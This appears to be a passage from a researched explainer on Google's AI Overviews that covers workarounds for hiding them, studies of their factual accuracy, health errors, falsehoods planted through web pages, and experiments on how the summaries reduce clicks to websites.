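| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web filter after a search | Yes, though sometimes under "More" | No | Yes | Yes, once selected |
| `udm=14` as the default search | Only with instructions | Yes, for address-bar searches | Partly, with a home-screen bookmark | Yes, for searches that use it |
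| "-ai" in the query | Only with instructions | No | Yes | Not reliably |
| Extension that hides Overviews | Yes, by searching an extension store | Until Google changes its page | Some do, in Firefox on Android | Usually, but it can miss new kinds |
| Brave browser's filters | Yes, if they already use Brave | Yes, while the filters match the page | Yes | Probably most, on the search engines it covers |
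| DuckDuckGo set to "never" | Yes | Until cookies are gone, in each browser | Yes | Yes for search summaries; the chatbot has its own switch |
| DuckDuckGo's "noai" address | Only if they know about it | Yes, as the default search | Yes | Yes for text; some AI images may remain |
| Kagi with automatic answers off | Yes, with a subscription | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the person asks for one |
| Brave Search with AI answers off | Yes | Until cookies are gone | Yes | Not always |

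No method that keeps Google's ordinary results page passes all four tests. For someone who uses Google on a computer and mostly wants links, `udm=14` is probably the best choice, because it takes a few minutes to set up and doesn't depend on a developer keeping up with Google's changes. An extension is the better choice for someone who wants the rest of Google's page, though it will likely fail now and then.

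### How many people use a workaround, and why so few

Nobody publishes a total for how many people hide the summaries, but user counts for browser extensions give a rough idea. The Chrome extension *Hide Google AI Overviews* had 50,000 users in early 2025, according to its Chrome Web Store listing, and more than 400,000 in 2026, according to the third-party site Chromeboard. The Firefox version, by Zbarnz, has about 38,000. Two other extensions, one by geekinchief and the other listed on the Chrome Web Store as *Hide Google AI Overviews and Mode*, have 100,000 each.

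That makes about 640,000 users in total, or roughly one for every 4,000 of the 2.5 billion people Google says use Overviews each month. The true share of people avoiding Overviews must be higher, because the total leaves out smaller extensions, everyone who uses `udm=14` or "-ai", and people who left Google, while Google's figure includes many people who search only on phones. But even if the real number were ten times as large, it would be about one person in 400.

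After Google announced its search changes in May 2026, DuckDuckGo's US app installs rose by an average of 18.1% over six days, according to Engadget's *DuckDuckGo reports a surge in installs after Google put more AI*. Traffic to the "noai" address tripled on May 28 and then settled at about 84% above its earlier average, Manila Bulletin reports. The timing makes Google's announcement a likely cause, although press coverage of DuckDuckGo may also have helped. DuckDuckGo, which benefits from the attention, gave only growth rates and no totals, so it's unclear how many people switched.

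Research on defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, suggests that the small numbers are weak evidence that nearly everyone is content with Overviews. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran a field experiment with American desktop users. When they changed people's default search engine from Google to Bing, many didn't change it back, which the researchers attribute to persistent inattention. Changing a search engine back takes less work than installing `udm=14`, and people know that other search engines exist, while they may never have heard of `udm=14`.

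In the same experiment, however, when the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Most people stayed with Google even though switching took almost no effort. So a prominent off switch for Overviews might get less use than the complaints suggest. The comparison isn't exact, because people can turn off a summary without giving up Google. An experiment that asked people to choose between Overviews and plain results would be much better evidence.

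Many people may not care enough about Overviews to look for a way to avoid them. In a browser experiment, Agarwal and Sen hid Overviews from 374 people for two weeks and compared them with 396 people who saw Google as usual. Afterward, more than 95% of each group either reported no change in their search page or weren't sure. People who don't notice when the summaries disappear probably don't strongly want to keep them, but they are also unlikely to spend time learning how to remove them.

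When Agarwal and Sen's extension sent a third group to AI Mode for every search, some participants responded by installing other extensions that added `udm=14` to their searches.

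## How accurate are the summaries?

Calling an AI Overview "accurate" can mean that its statements are true, that the cited pages support them, or that those pages are reliable. A summary can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes two errors. When Google was asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the Overview gave 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Weak sources probably caused that mistake. Of the three pages the Overview cited, a Facebook post had no date, a travel blog was vague, and Wikipedia gave both years. When Google was asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview stated that there was no record of his induction, even though it cited the Hall's own website, which lists him.

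### Do the cited pages support the summaries?

Google argues that grounding makes Overviews more dependable than chatbots and that they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM [large language model] experiences might". Xu and colleagues tested this claim on the summaries from their crawl of trending searches.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, first split each summary into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own. A sentence listing the channels for the NFL draft, for example, became one claim per channel. This produced 98,020 claims from 7,491 summaries, or about 13 per summary. The model then compared every claim with the text of all the pages its summary cited.

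| Result | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Not found in the cited pages | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page described a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page gave 2023) |

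The last three rows are the unsupported claims, 11.0% in total. As the examples show, an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false or important. The tickets may well be on AXS, and the mistake about the Moon would harm few readers.

One language model's check of another may be unreliable, so two people reviewed samples of the work by hand. They agreed with 98 of 100 of the model's verdicts, and the other two were too favorable to the summary. The step that split summaries into claims was weaker. It rarely produced a faulty claim, but it missed about one in six of the facts in the summaries, so those facts were not checked against the sources.

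The 11.0% figure is probably too high, mainly because the crawler couldn't read everything that Google cited. It skipped Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and other social media, and it read only the opening of 262 paywalled pages. A claim that came from a YouTube video would count as unsupported. Xu and colleagues calculated that if the unread social media pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so the real rate is likely between the two.

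Some pages also changed before the crawler reached them. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, only 48.2% of claims matched their sources, largely because the forecasts had changed. Since every search was a trending query sent from Virginia, the results may not apply to ordinary searches or other countries.

### How many summaries contain an unsupported claim?

Even a low error rate per claim adds up over a whole summary. If errors were independent, the chance that a summary of 13 claims contained at least one would be:

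- for a contradicted claim, 1 − (1 − 0.027)¹³ ≈ 30%
- for any unsupported claim, 1 − (1 − 0.110)¹³ ≈ 78%

Errors aren't independent, though. A summary that misreads its main source may get five things wrong, and this clustering leaves more summaries with no errors. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of summaries were fully supported, so 58.1% had at least one unsupported claim, well below 78%. They don't give the share of summaries with a contradicted claim, but it is probably below 30% for the same reason.

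In the median summary, 93% of the claims were supported, or all but about one. In 205 summaries (2.7%), fewer than half of the claims were supported, and 64 of those summaries had no supported claims.

### Why other tests find less support

Two other tests from 2026 found much lower rates of support. Oumi, a startup that makes software for checking AI-written text, ran one at the New York Times's request. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues ran the other, on health questions, in September (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026).

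| Test | Questions | What the claim was compared with | Share supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Every page cited anywhere in the summary | 89.0% |
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions | The specific passages that the citations pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | The pages cited for that particular statement | 56.7% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the differences in the third column. Suppose a summary cites eight pages and attaches the wrong one to a sentence. Xu and colleagues would count the sentence as supported if any of the eight backed it up, while Agnoli and colleagues would not. Oumi was stricter in another way, because it didn't count a fact from elsewhere on the correct page.

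The subject doesn't seem to explain the difference. Health was the best category in Xu and colleagues' study, with 94.8% of claims supported, though that category had only 74 summaries. Question difficulty doesn't explain much either. In the health test, the software found support for 52.2% of statements on the simplest questions and 46.3% on the most complex.

The results also depend on the checking software. Agnoli and colleagues used an Oumi model that was stricter than human checkers and found support for only 47.1% of the statements. Correcting for this gave the 56.7% in the table, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. But their human checkers found support for only 67% of a sample of 100 statements, so the software's strictness can't fully explain the low score.

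Xu and colleagues' test is the most useful of the three for finding out whether Google is making things up. The other two more closely match what happens when a reader clicks the link beside a sentence and looks for the fact. Fairly often, the reader won't find it there, though it may be on another page that the summary cites.

The summaries don't always link to sources. Agnoli and colleagues found that 20.8% of statements in the health summaries were factual claims without a citation. About 9% of the summaries had no sources at all, rising to 17.6% for questions they classed as high risk. Aral and colleagues found that in 2025, Overviews showed sources for only half of Covid searches, compared with 92% of other searches.

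### Are the cited pages reliable?

The two largest studies of source quality reached opposite conclusions. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using a measure that combines several expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Reuters gets 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the sites on the first page of results. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search did.

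Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which sorts news outlets into a few broad classes. Outlets in the same class can differ a lot in reliability, and Xu and colleagues thought a finer scale might produce a different result. But the rating scale doesn't seem to be the main reason the two studies' results differ. When Xu and colleagues repeated their own comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, the Overviews still scored higher.

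The choice of search results to compare the Overviews with matters more. Half of the first-page links in Xu and colleagues' data went to social media, video sites and forums, compared with 14.2% of the links in Overviews. Many of those first-page links were far down the page, where few people look. The Overviews scored 0.740, below the top result's 0.777. They also scored slightly below the top three and the top five results, and scored higher only when compared with the top ten.

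The two studies may not disagree much if Aral and colleagues' traditional results were mostly high-ranking links. Aral and colleagues also ran a fixed set of queries worldwide, while the other study used trending American ones.

Agnoli and colleagues compared the health summaries with the top five results and judged individual pages instead of whole sites. The top results did better on four of six criteria, such as having a qualified author or publisher and disclosing who paid for the page, but the differences were small. Overviews drew more on commercial publishers like WebMD and Healthline, while the top results included more pages from hospitals and government health services.

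The sources in Overviews seem to be better than those on the first page of search results as a whole, but slightly worse than the few links at the top. The comparison with the top links is the relevant one for someone who would otherwise have clicked one of them.

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a summary's sources was largely unrelated to whether those sources supported its claims, so Google couldn't fix unsupported claims just by citing better websites.

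### Are the answers true?

Oumi ran the best-known test of whether Overviews give the right answer. It used SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions that OpenAI wrote along with their answers. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

But the share of correct answers that came in summaries their sources didn't fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Only 39% of the February summaries were both correct and fully supported. A newer model may have learned more in training and so rely less on the pages it cites, but Oumi couldn't see what text Google gave the model.

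The 91% figure measures only whether Overviews answered the question asked correctly. If the question was when a museum opened, Oumi counted an Overview with the right year as correct even if it named the wrong founder.

Google told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. The wrong answers probably don't affect the results much, since Oumi points out that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on SimpleQA and Google's own corrected version of it. The second objection is stronger, because SimpleQA's questions are meant to be hard, and someone looking up how to boil an egg is less likely to get a wrong answer.

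This also weakens the study's most repeated claim, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make about 51 million of those answers wrong. This assumes that every search produces an Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. If only 42% of searches produce an Overview, as in Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment, the figure falls to about 22 million, and easier questions would lower it further.

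Common Sense Media, an American organization that reviews technology for families, tested Google between May and July 2026 using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. Its *Google Search* (2026) reports that Overviews were right 85% to 90% of the time on questions with known answers, such as who holds a public office. This is close to Oumi's result, though the questions were quite different. AI Mode did somewhat better, at 90% to 100%.

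Both features did worse on recent news, and were fully accurate only about 75% of the time on stories from the previous few days. Often the general account was right but details were wrong, such as the number of cases in a disease outbreak. The Miami Herald article describes a worse failure from late 2025. A man in Toronto asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the Overview replied that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, even though a news headline about it appeared just below.

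Overviews did worst on questions that assumed something false. They rejected the false assumption only about half the time, compared with about 80% for AI Mode. When testers asked about a Supreme Court ruling on student data privacy "last Thursday", the Overview described a unanimous decision and named the defendant, although there had been no such ruling. A pupil who has misremembered a fact could easily ask a question like this, and the summary might confirm the mistake.

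Google told PBS News that the report used "ambiguous and contrived queries" and that it couldn't reproduce many of the responses (Grabenstein, 2026, *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*). The first point is fair for some tests, since the testers wrote the false questions to be tricky. The second is weaker because Google's answers vary, so Google could fail to reproduce a bad answer that a child had seen. When Common Sense Media repeated identical history questions, 43% of the repeats differed in accuracy, depth or perspective.

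The mistakes that made Overviews famous in May 2024, like the advice to eat rocks for their nutrients, are a poor guide to how accurate the summaries are now. Google has replaced the model several times since, and today's errors tend to be harder to spot, such as a wrong but plausible opening date for a museum.

Google warns under Overviews that AI can make mistakes and that users should double-check, but Common Sense Media found that the warning doesn't always appear. The warning doesn't necessarily determine who is responsible for an error. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

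### Health questions

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into misleading health advice in Overviews. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* describes two of the cases. One Overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which is the opposite of what they should do and could leave them less able to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery. Another listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for the patient's sex or ethnicity, so a person could mistake a worrying result for a healthy one. Google has called Overviews "helpful" and "reliable". The Guardian's cases show that serious errors happen, but they can't show how often, because reporters looked for them after health charities and professionals raised concerns.

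Agnoli and colleagues give a better idea of the rate. They sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote a separate marking scheme for each question. The schemes award points for things a good answer should include and deduct points for specific errors. GPT-4.1 did the marking, and its judgments matched those of physicians about as well as physicians matched one another.

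The summaries earned only 38.2% of the available points, mostly because they left things out. Omissions accounted for 89% of the points they lost on accuracy, and incorrect statements accounted for the other 11%. The marking schemes were also designed for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than an Overview.

For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions contained at least one. For example, a summary might include advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The summaries with these errors make up about 13% of all summaries in the test, assuming the rest had no such errors, but nobody checked the rest in the same way.

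Overviews did much better on emergencies. When a question called for urgent care, 94.9% of the summaries said so with appropriate urgency.

HealthBench questions are much longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words. The researchers repeated their analysis using only questions of 44 words or fewer and got similar results, but many of those are still long for a search box. The 22.2% figure probably applies better to detailed descriptions of symptoms than to short searches like "flu symptoms".

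Readers can't use the citations to tell which health summaries to trust. Summaries with no sources scored about the same as those with sources, and a summary's accuracy was unrelated to how well its cited pages supported it. Google may be finding some of the citations after the model has written the answer, or the model may be relying mostly on its training, but the study can't show which.

In their study of baby care and pregnancy, Hu and colleagues compared each Overview with the featured snippet on the same results page. The two answers were inconsistent on 33% of the 322 pages that had both. The study is known for this figure, which Xu and colleagues wrongly describe as covering inconsistencies between Overviews and their cited sources.

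When the two answers disagree, the Overview may be the correct one, so this figure isn't an error rate. Direct yes-or-no contradictions made up only 1.8% of the pairs. In 18.7%, the two answers gave different numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts, and in 11.8% they differed in some other way, such as how serious a risk was. But a parent who reads both still has to decide which to believe, with little help from the page.

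Hu and colleagues also found that only 11% of the Overviews advised the reader to consult a doctor or other professional. Whether this is a problem depends on the question, since a parent who asks when babies start to smile probably doesn't need a doctor. Featured snippets, the feature that came before the AI summaries, did worse on two measures. Only 7% gave this advice, and they were less often relevant to the question.

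For someone in a crisis, a summary's failure to mention help can matter more than a factual error. Common Sense Media identified 214 test searches from its child accounts that clearly called for a hotline or medical referral. Overviews included one 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%. After searches about losing weight, a tester wrote "I feel better after I vomit", and the Overview replied that this was normal. AI Mode was better at connecting such searches, which suggests that Google could improve Overviews with technology it already has.

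### Planted falsehoods

People can also deliberately put false information into Overviews. Lily Ray, who works on AI search at the marketing agency Amsive, told the New York Times that someone who wants to be known as a leading expert only has to write a blog post claiming to be one. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, tested this by publishing a list of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a South Dakota championship that didn't exist. A day later, according to the Miami Herald, Google was ranking him first and citing the championship.

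Google replied that its AI features have the same protections as the rest of Search, that these block the overwhelming majority of spam, and that most such examples involve searches nobody would really make. Few people do search for hot-dog-eating journalists, and the trick works best on obscure subjects like this, where no other page contradicts the false one.

But most people's names are obscure subjects too, and looking up a new acquaintance is a sensible precaution. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI case against an Oregon man and a partner who allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. The FBI says the man used manipulated Overviews to convince women that he was an NFL player, so looking him up would have made the lie more convincing.

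Fake customer-service numbers could work the same way. A scammer publishes a page that pairs a well-known company's name with the scammer's own phone number, and an Overview repeats the number to someone who needs help with an account. A strange web address or clumsy design might have made the person suspicious of the original page, but the Overview leaves out those clues. There don't seem to be any good figures on how often this happens.

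Overviews can contain bad phone numbers even when nobody has planted them. Common Sense Media found that both Overviews and AI Mode sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023. Getting a phone number from the organization's own website is safer.

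## Do people search and click differently when a summary appears?

Hardly anyone opens the pages cited in AI Overviews to check them, which makes errors in the Overviews matter more. People also click fewer of the ordinary results when an Overview appears. The best evidence comes from a panel of Americans who let researchers record their browsing and from an experiment that quietly removed Overviews from some people's results pages.

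### What people did on 91,121 results pages

In March 2025, Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults. The survey firm Ipsos had recruited them from a sample of home addresses, so they should represent the country better than online volunteers would. That month, 647 of them used Google, and they visited its results pages 91,121 times in total.

For *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Pew Research Center researchers had the address of every page a person visited, but not its contents. In April they reran each search, saved the results page, and compared its links with the next address the person had visited. They counted a match as a click, and leaving the browser for at least five seconds as ending the session.

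| What the person did next | Pages with an Overview | Pages without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining visits, about two-thirds of the total, people searched Google again or went to a website that wasn't among the results.

These click rates are probably too low. Google's results change, so someone could have clicked a link in March that was gone by April, and the researchers would have recorded that person as leaving for an unrelated site. They also saved no more than three sources per Overview, so they could have missed a click on a fourth. The gap between pages with and without an Overview is more reliable than the rates. Some pages may have gained or lost an Overview between March and April, but that would usually make the gap look smaller than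 it was.

PPC Land reports that Google objected to the study's "flawed methodology" and said its set of searches didn't represent Google's traffic. A panel of Americans can't represent Google's users worldwide, but that wouldn't explain why the Americans clicked about half as often on pages with an Overview as on pages without one.

A better objection is that Google chooses which searches get an Overview. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg needs one number and might leave without clicking anyway, while someone who types a bank's name almost certainly wants to visit its website. If Google shows Overviews mainly for searches like the first, results pages with Overviews would get fewer clicks even if nobody read the summaries.

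Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the odds of a click while holding other measured differences constant. Theirs took account of the length of the search, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click in general. The coefficient for an Overview was −0.68. The model works in logarithms, so to get the effect on the odds one calculates:

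e^(−0.68) ≈ 0.51

The odds of a click were therefore roughly half as high when an Overview appeared. Halving the odds turns a 15% chance of clicking into about 8%. This drop is nearly the same as the raw difference in the table, so the wording of the searches and the habits of the people making them don't seem to explain much of it.

The gap was somewhat smaller for longer searches. Differences between people were larger than the effect of an Overview. Someone one standard deviation above average in their tendency to click had about five times the average person's odds of clicking.

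The regression still can't prove that Overviews caused the difference, because it controls for the form of the search but not for what the person wanted. Two three-word searches, for example, can have different purposes. Chapekis and colleagues therefore make no causal claim.

### What happened when researchers removed the summaries

Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by randomly assigning who saw Overviews. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 entered the experiment, according to PPC Land. The researchers excluded 19 people who evaluated search results for Google, since their searches were unlikely to be typical.

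A browser extension randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups for two weeks. The control group saw Google as usual. For the second group, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the 295 people in the third group to AI Mode whenever they searched. Removing the Overviews barely affected loading times, and hardly anyone noticed they were gone.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered their plan for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* the day before they began collecting data. The plan listed clicks as a main outcome and included separate analyses by type of search and by the Overview's position on the page. This makes it less likely that they tried many comparisons and reported only the striking ones. They planned for about 1,500 participants, but also calculated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in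 clicks.

The table gives the results from their April draft. For people whose Overviews were missing, the extension recorded which searches would have had one.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Searches that trigger an Overview** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Advertisement clicks per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
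| **Searches that don't trigger one** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

Overviews reduced organic clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. On other searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups behaved about the same. A difference there would have suggested that the groups weren't comparable or that the extension affected people in some other way.

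Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June. They now estimate that organic clicks fell by 39.8% and that the share of searches ending without a click rose from 54% to 73%, an increase of 19 percentage points, or 34.5% in relative terms. Agarwal also presented these estimates at a seminar (*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, 2026).

Some reports confuse the effect of adding Overviews with the effect of removing them. A change from 0.61 clicks to 0.38 is a fall of 38%, but a change from 0.38 to 0.61 is a rise of about 60%, because the starting number is smaller. The blog post *Google's bounce clicks defence just collapsed under a test* reports that clicks rose by 38% when the researchers removed Overviews, which understates the increase.

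After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the control group and the group without Overviews. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that people who got Overviews back clicked less, and people who lost them clicked more. A hidden difference between the groups could not easily explain this.

The experiment also makes it more likely that most of the gap Pew found was a real effect of the summaries. Chapekis and colleagues could only compare searches with and without an Overview. The same comparison within Agarwal and Sen's control group gives 0.38 clicks with an Overview and 0.63 without, a gap of 40%, which is very close to the 38% from the experiment. In this sample, the searches that got Overviews would therefore have led to nearly as many clicks as other searches if Google had left the summaries out. The same may not be true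 of the Pew panel, which searched almost a year earlier, when Google showed fewer Overviews.

### Which clicks disappear

The lost clicks come almost entirely from searches with the Overview at the very top of the page. Those searches averaged 0.32 organic clicks with the Overview and 0.60 without it. When Google placed the Overview lower down, the averages were 0.68 and 0.69. More than 80% of Overviews are at the top, according to the April draft, so the overall effect is large.

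Google might be able to prevent the loss of clicks by moving the Overview down the page, but the experiment didn't test this. Google chose the positions, and it may put an Overview lower when it expects people to want a particular website. A proper test would place the same Overview higher or lower at random.

The highest-ranked results lose the most clicks when an Overview appears. The first organic result got 0.12 clicks per search with an Overview at the top and 0.23 when the extension removed it. The second and third results also lost clicks, and results further down had fewer to lose. Because the top links tend to be slightly better sources than the pages Overviews cite, some people rely on slightly worse sources when they stop at the summary.

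PPC Land reports that the June revision also divides searches by purpose. The effect was clear for the 71% of searches that were informational, meaning people wanted to learn something. The experiment found no measurable change when people were trying to reach a particular website or buy something. Google shows far fewer Overviews for those searches, so the experiment had less data on them and could have missed a small effect.

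Overviews reduced clicks more for people over 37 than for younger participants, and more for people who had described themselves as comfortable with AI tools. The researchers found no difference by gender, race or trust in AI-generated information. The differences by age and comfort with AI barely reached statistical significance, and with five comparisons there is a fair chance that at least one is a fluke.

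Links inside the Overview don't make up for the loss. Agarwal and Sen found that these links supplied about 8% of all clicks. In an interview for Seufert's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen said this was higher than Pew's figure of 1%, but Pew's figure is a share of page visits, not clicks. On pages with Overviews, Pew found that people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%, so roughly one click in nine went to a cited source. That is close to Agarwal and Sen's share, so the two studies probably agree more than they seem to.

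Some websites may benefit much more from being cited. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, describes a site that opted out of Google's AI features to see how many visitors it would lose. This is a sensible way to measure the value of being cited, but the estimate comes from one site and covers AI Mode as well as Overviews.

### Advertisements and the number of searches

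Overviews had no measurable effect on ad clicks. People clicked an ad in about 2% of searches that triggered an Overview, whether or not they saw the summary. With so few clicks, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

Google's Liz Reid told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that people click fewer ads when Overviews are on the page but also search more, which makes up for it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Watch Google's Liz Reid Interviewed By WSJ On AI Search* (2025).

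The experiment found no clear evidence that Overviews increase searching. Participants in the control group who stayed for the full two weeks made an average of 98 searches, and those without Overviews made about five fewer. That difference could easily be due to chance. But the margin of error runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so the experiment can't rule out that Overviews lead people to search quite a bit more.

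Total clicks per person are more informative here because they include any change in how often people search. Over the two weeks, people who saw Overviews made about 51 organic clicks each, and people who didn't made about 60. So in this group, Overviews reduced total visits from Google to other websites by about 15%. This is much less than 38% because most searches had no Overview. If Google shows Overviews on more searches, the total reduction should grow even if the effect on each search stays the same.

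### Did people miss the summaries?

At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how satisfied they were with Google Search, how good the information was, and how easy it was to find. Average ratings were about 4 out of 5 on all three questions, with or without Overviews. More than 90% of eligible participants responded. They had little reason to inflate their ratings, because the researchers had already paid the bonus and told them their answers wouldn't affect it.

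This result is awkward for Google, which presents Overviews as an improvement to search. The summaries answered enough questions to prevent many clicks, but people without them were just as satisfied clicking links. In the interview with Seufert, Agarwal attributed this to people reading whatever is at the top of the page. They stop at an Overview if it has the answer, or open a good link, and are equally satisfied either way.

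The survey is a fairly imprecise measure, though. Agarwal pointed out that an Overview might save a few seconds each time, which people might have forgotten by the end of two weeks. The researchers didn't test whether people found correct answers or found them faster, as other experiments have. The result doesn't give Google's critics much support either, since people who had Overviews throughout were no less satisfied than people who didn't have them.

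The survey suggests that the average person would lose little, or at least little they would notice, by turning Overviews off. It can't show how much an off switch would matter to the minority who strongly dislike the summaries, because the average could stay the same while some people became happier and others less happy.

### People sent to AI Mode

In the survey, the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings than the control group. Its ratings were 1.14 points lower for satisfaction, 1.15 points lower for quality of information, and 0.87 points lower for ease of finding information, according to PPC Land.

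People in this group also visited fewer websites. They made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group across all searches, and 70% of their searches ended without a click, compared with 60%. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation, including follow-up questions, as one search. This would tend to inflate clicks per search, so the true drop could be larger.

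These figures are only suggestive because so many people left. Some uninstalled the extension, and others got around it with `udm=14`. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the average rating would likely have been lower if everyone had stayed. The two groups may also have differed in how often they click.

The low ratings also don't show how people would rate AI Mode if they chose when to use it. The extension opened it for every search, including searches for a website's name, where a conversation is a nuisance. Someone who opens AI Mode to plan a holiday could like it much more. The participants may have disliked the lack of choice as much as the answers.

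### English Wikipedia and its other editions

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied a single website, Wikipedia, instead of individual searchers. The English edition has many American readers, while the German and French editions have relatively few. If English articles lost visitors from search engines after Overviews launched in the US in May 2024, and the same articles in German and French did not, Overviews would be a likely reason.

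This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the change in English traffic with the change in the other language's traffic over the same months, so a general decline in Wikipedia readership would cancel out. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan matched about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and a similar number with their French versions. In the current version of the paper, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French. They calculate that this is about 100 million fewer visits a month.

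The estimate is far below the experiment's 38%, but the two numbers measure different things. Agarwal and Sen looked only at searches that triggered an Overview. The Wikipedia figure averages over every visit from a search engine, including visits from outside the United States, from other search engines, and from searches with no Overview. Wikipedia may also get some visitors back through citations, since Overviews cite it often. But the figure leaves out readers who would have arrived from a search and then followed links to more articles, so its total loss could be greater.

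An earlier version of the paper gave a much larger fall in daily page views, 15%, and some accounts may still use that figure. That version compared English articles with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese ones and counted all visits, not just those from search engines. The choice of comparison language seems to matter a lot. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared the English articles with Japanese ones using the new measure, they found a fall of 16.5%, though over a shorter period. They trust the German and French comparisons more because those editions' readers are more like the English edition's.

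Even the 5% estimate depends on English traffic otherwise moving in step with German and French traffic. The researchers found that the result holds if other causes made the languages drift apart after the launch, as long as that drift was no more than about 40% of the largest change before the launch for German, and 35% for French. That is a small margin, given how many other things could have affected one language's readers, such as an American election or faster adoption of chatbots. The direction of the effect is believable because it agrees with the experiment, but its size is less certain.

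Google disputes the paper's measure of search visits, according to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

### Google's reply: stable totals and better clicks

Google's main response is that websites aren't losing much of value. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) wrote that total organic clicks from Google had been "relatively stable" compared with the year before, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the person doesn't quickly go back to the results. The post includes no figures for either claim. In an April 2026 interview, Reid argued that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, finds a fact and leaves (Search Engine Land, *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*).

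In the experiment, removing Overviews didn't make the average visit worse, which it should have done if Overviews mainly prevent worthless visits that end in a bounce. Search Engine Journal reports that in both groups, about 4 in 10 clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction. Time spent on the websites didn't differ measurably either.

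A rough calculation shows how large a difference Google's argument would predict. In the June figures, people made 0.37 clicks per search with Overviews and 0.62 without them, so about 40% of the clicks in the group without Overviews were extra ones. Suppose all of the extra visits had been bounces and the rest had bounced at the usual 18%. The average would then have been:

0.60 × 18% + 0.40 × 100% ≈ 51%

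If the extra visits had been just twice as likely to bounce as the others, the average bounce rate would have risen to about 25%. The experiment could have missed a small difference in quality, but probably not one large enough to make the lost visits worthless.

Google may be measuring something else. Sen suggested to Seufert that it might be looking at purchases, which the extension couldn't record, or at clicks on links inside Overviews, which were too few to analyze separately. Google has far more data than the two researchers collected with their extension, and it could settle the matter by publishing some of it. But Reid's post defines a quality click by whether the person quickly returns to the results, and the experiment found no improvement on a very similar measure.

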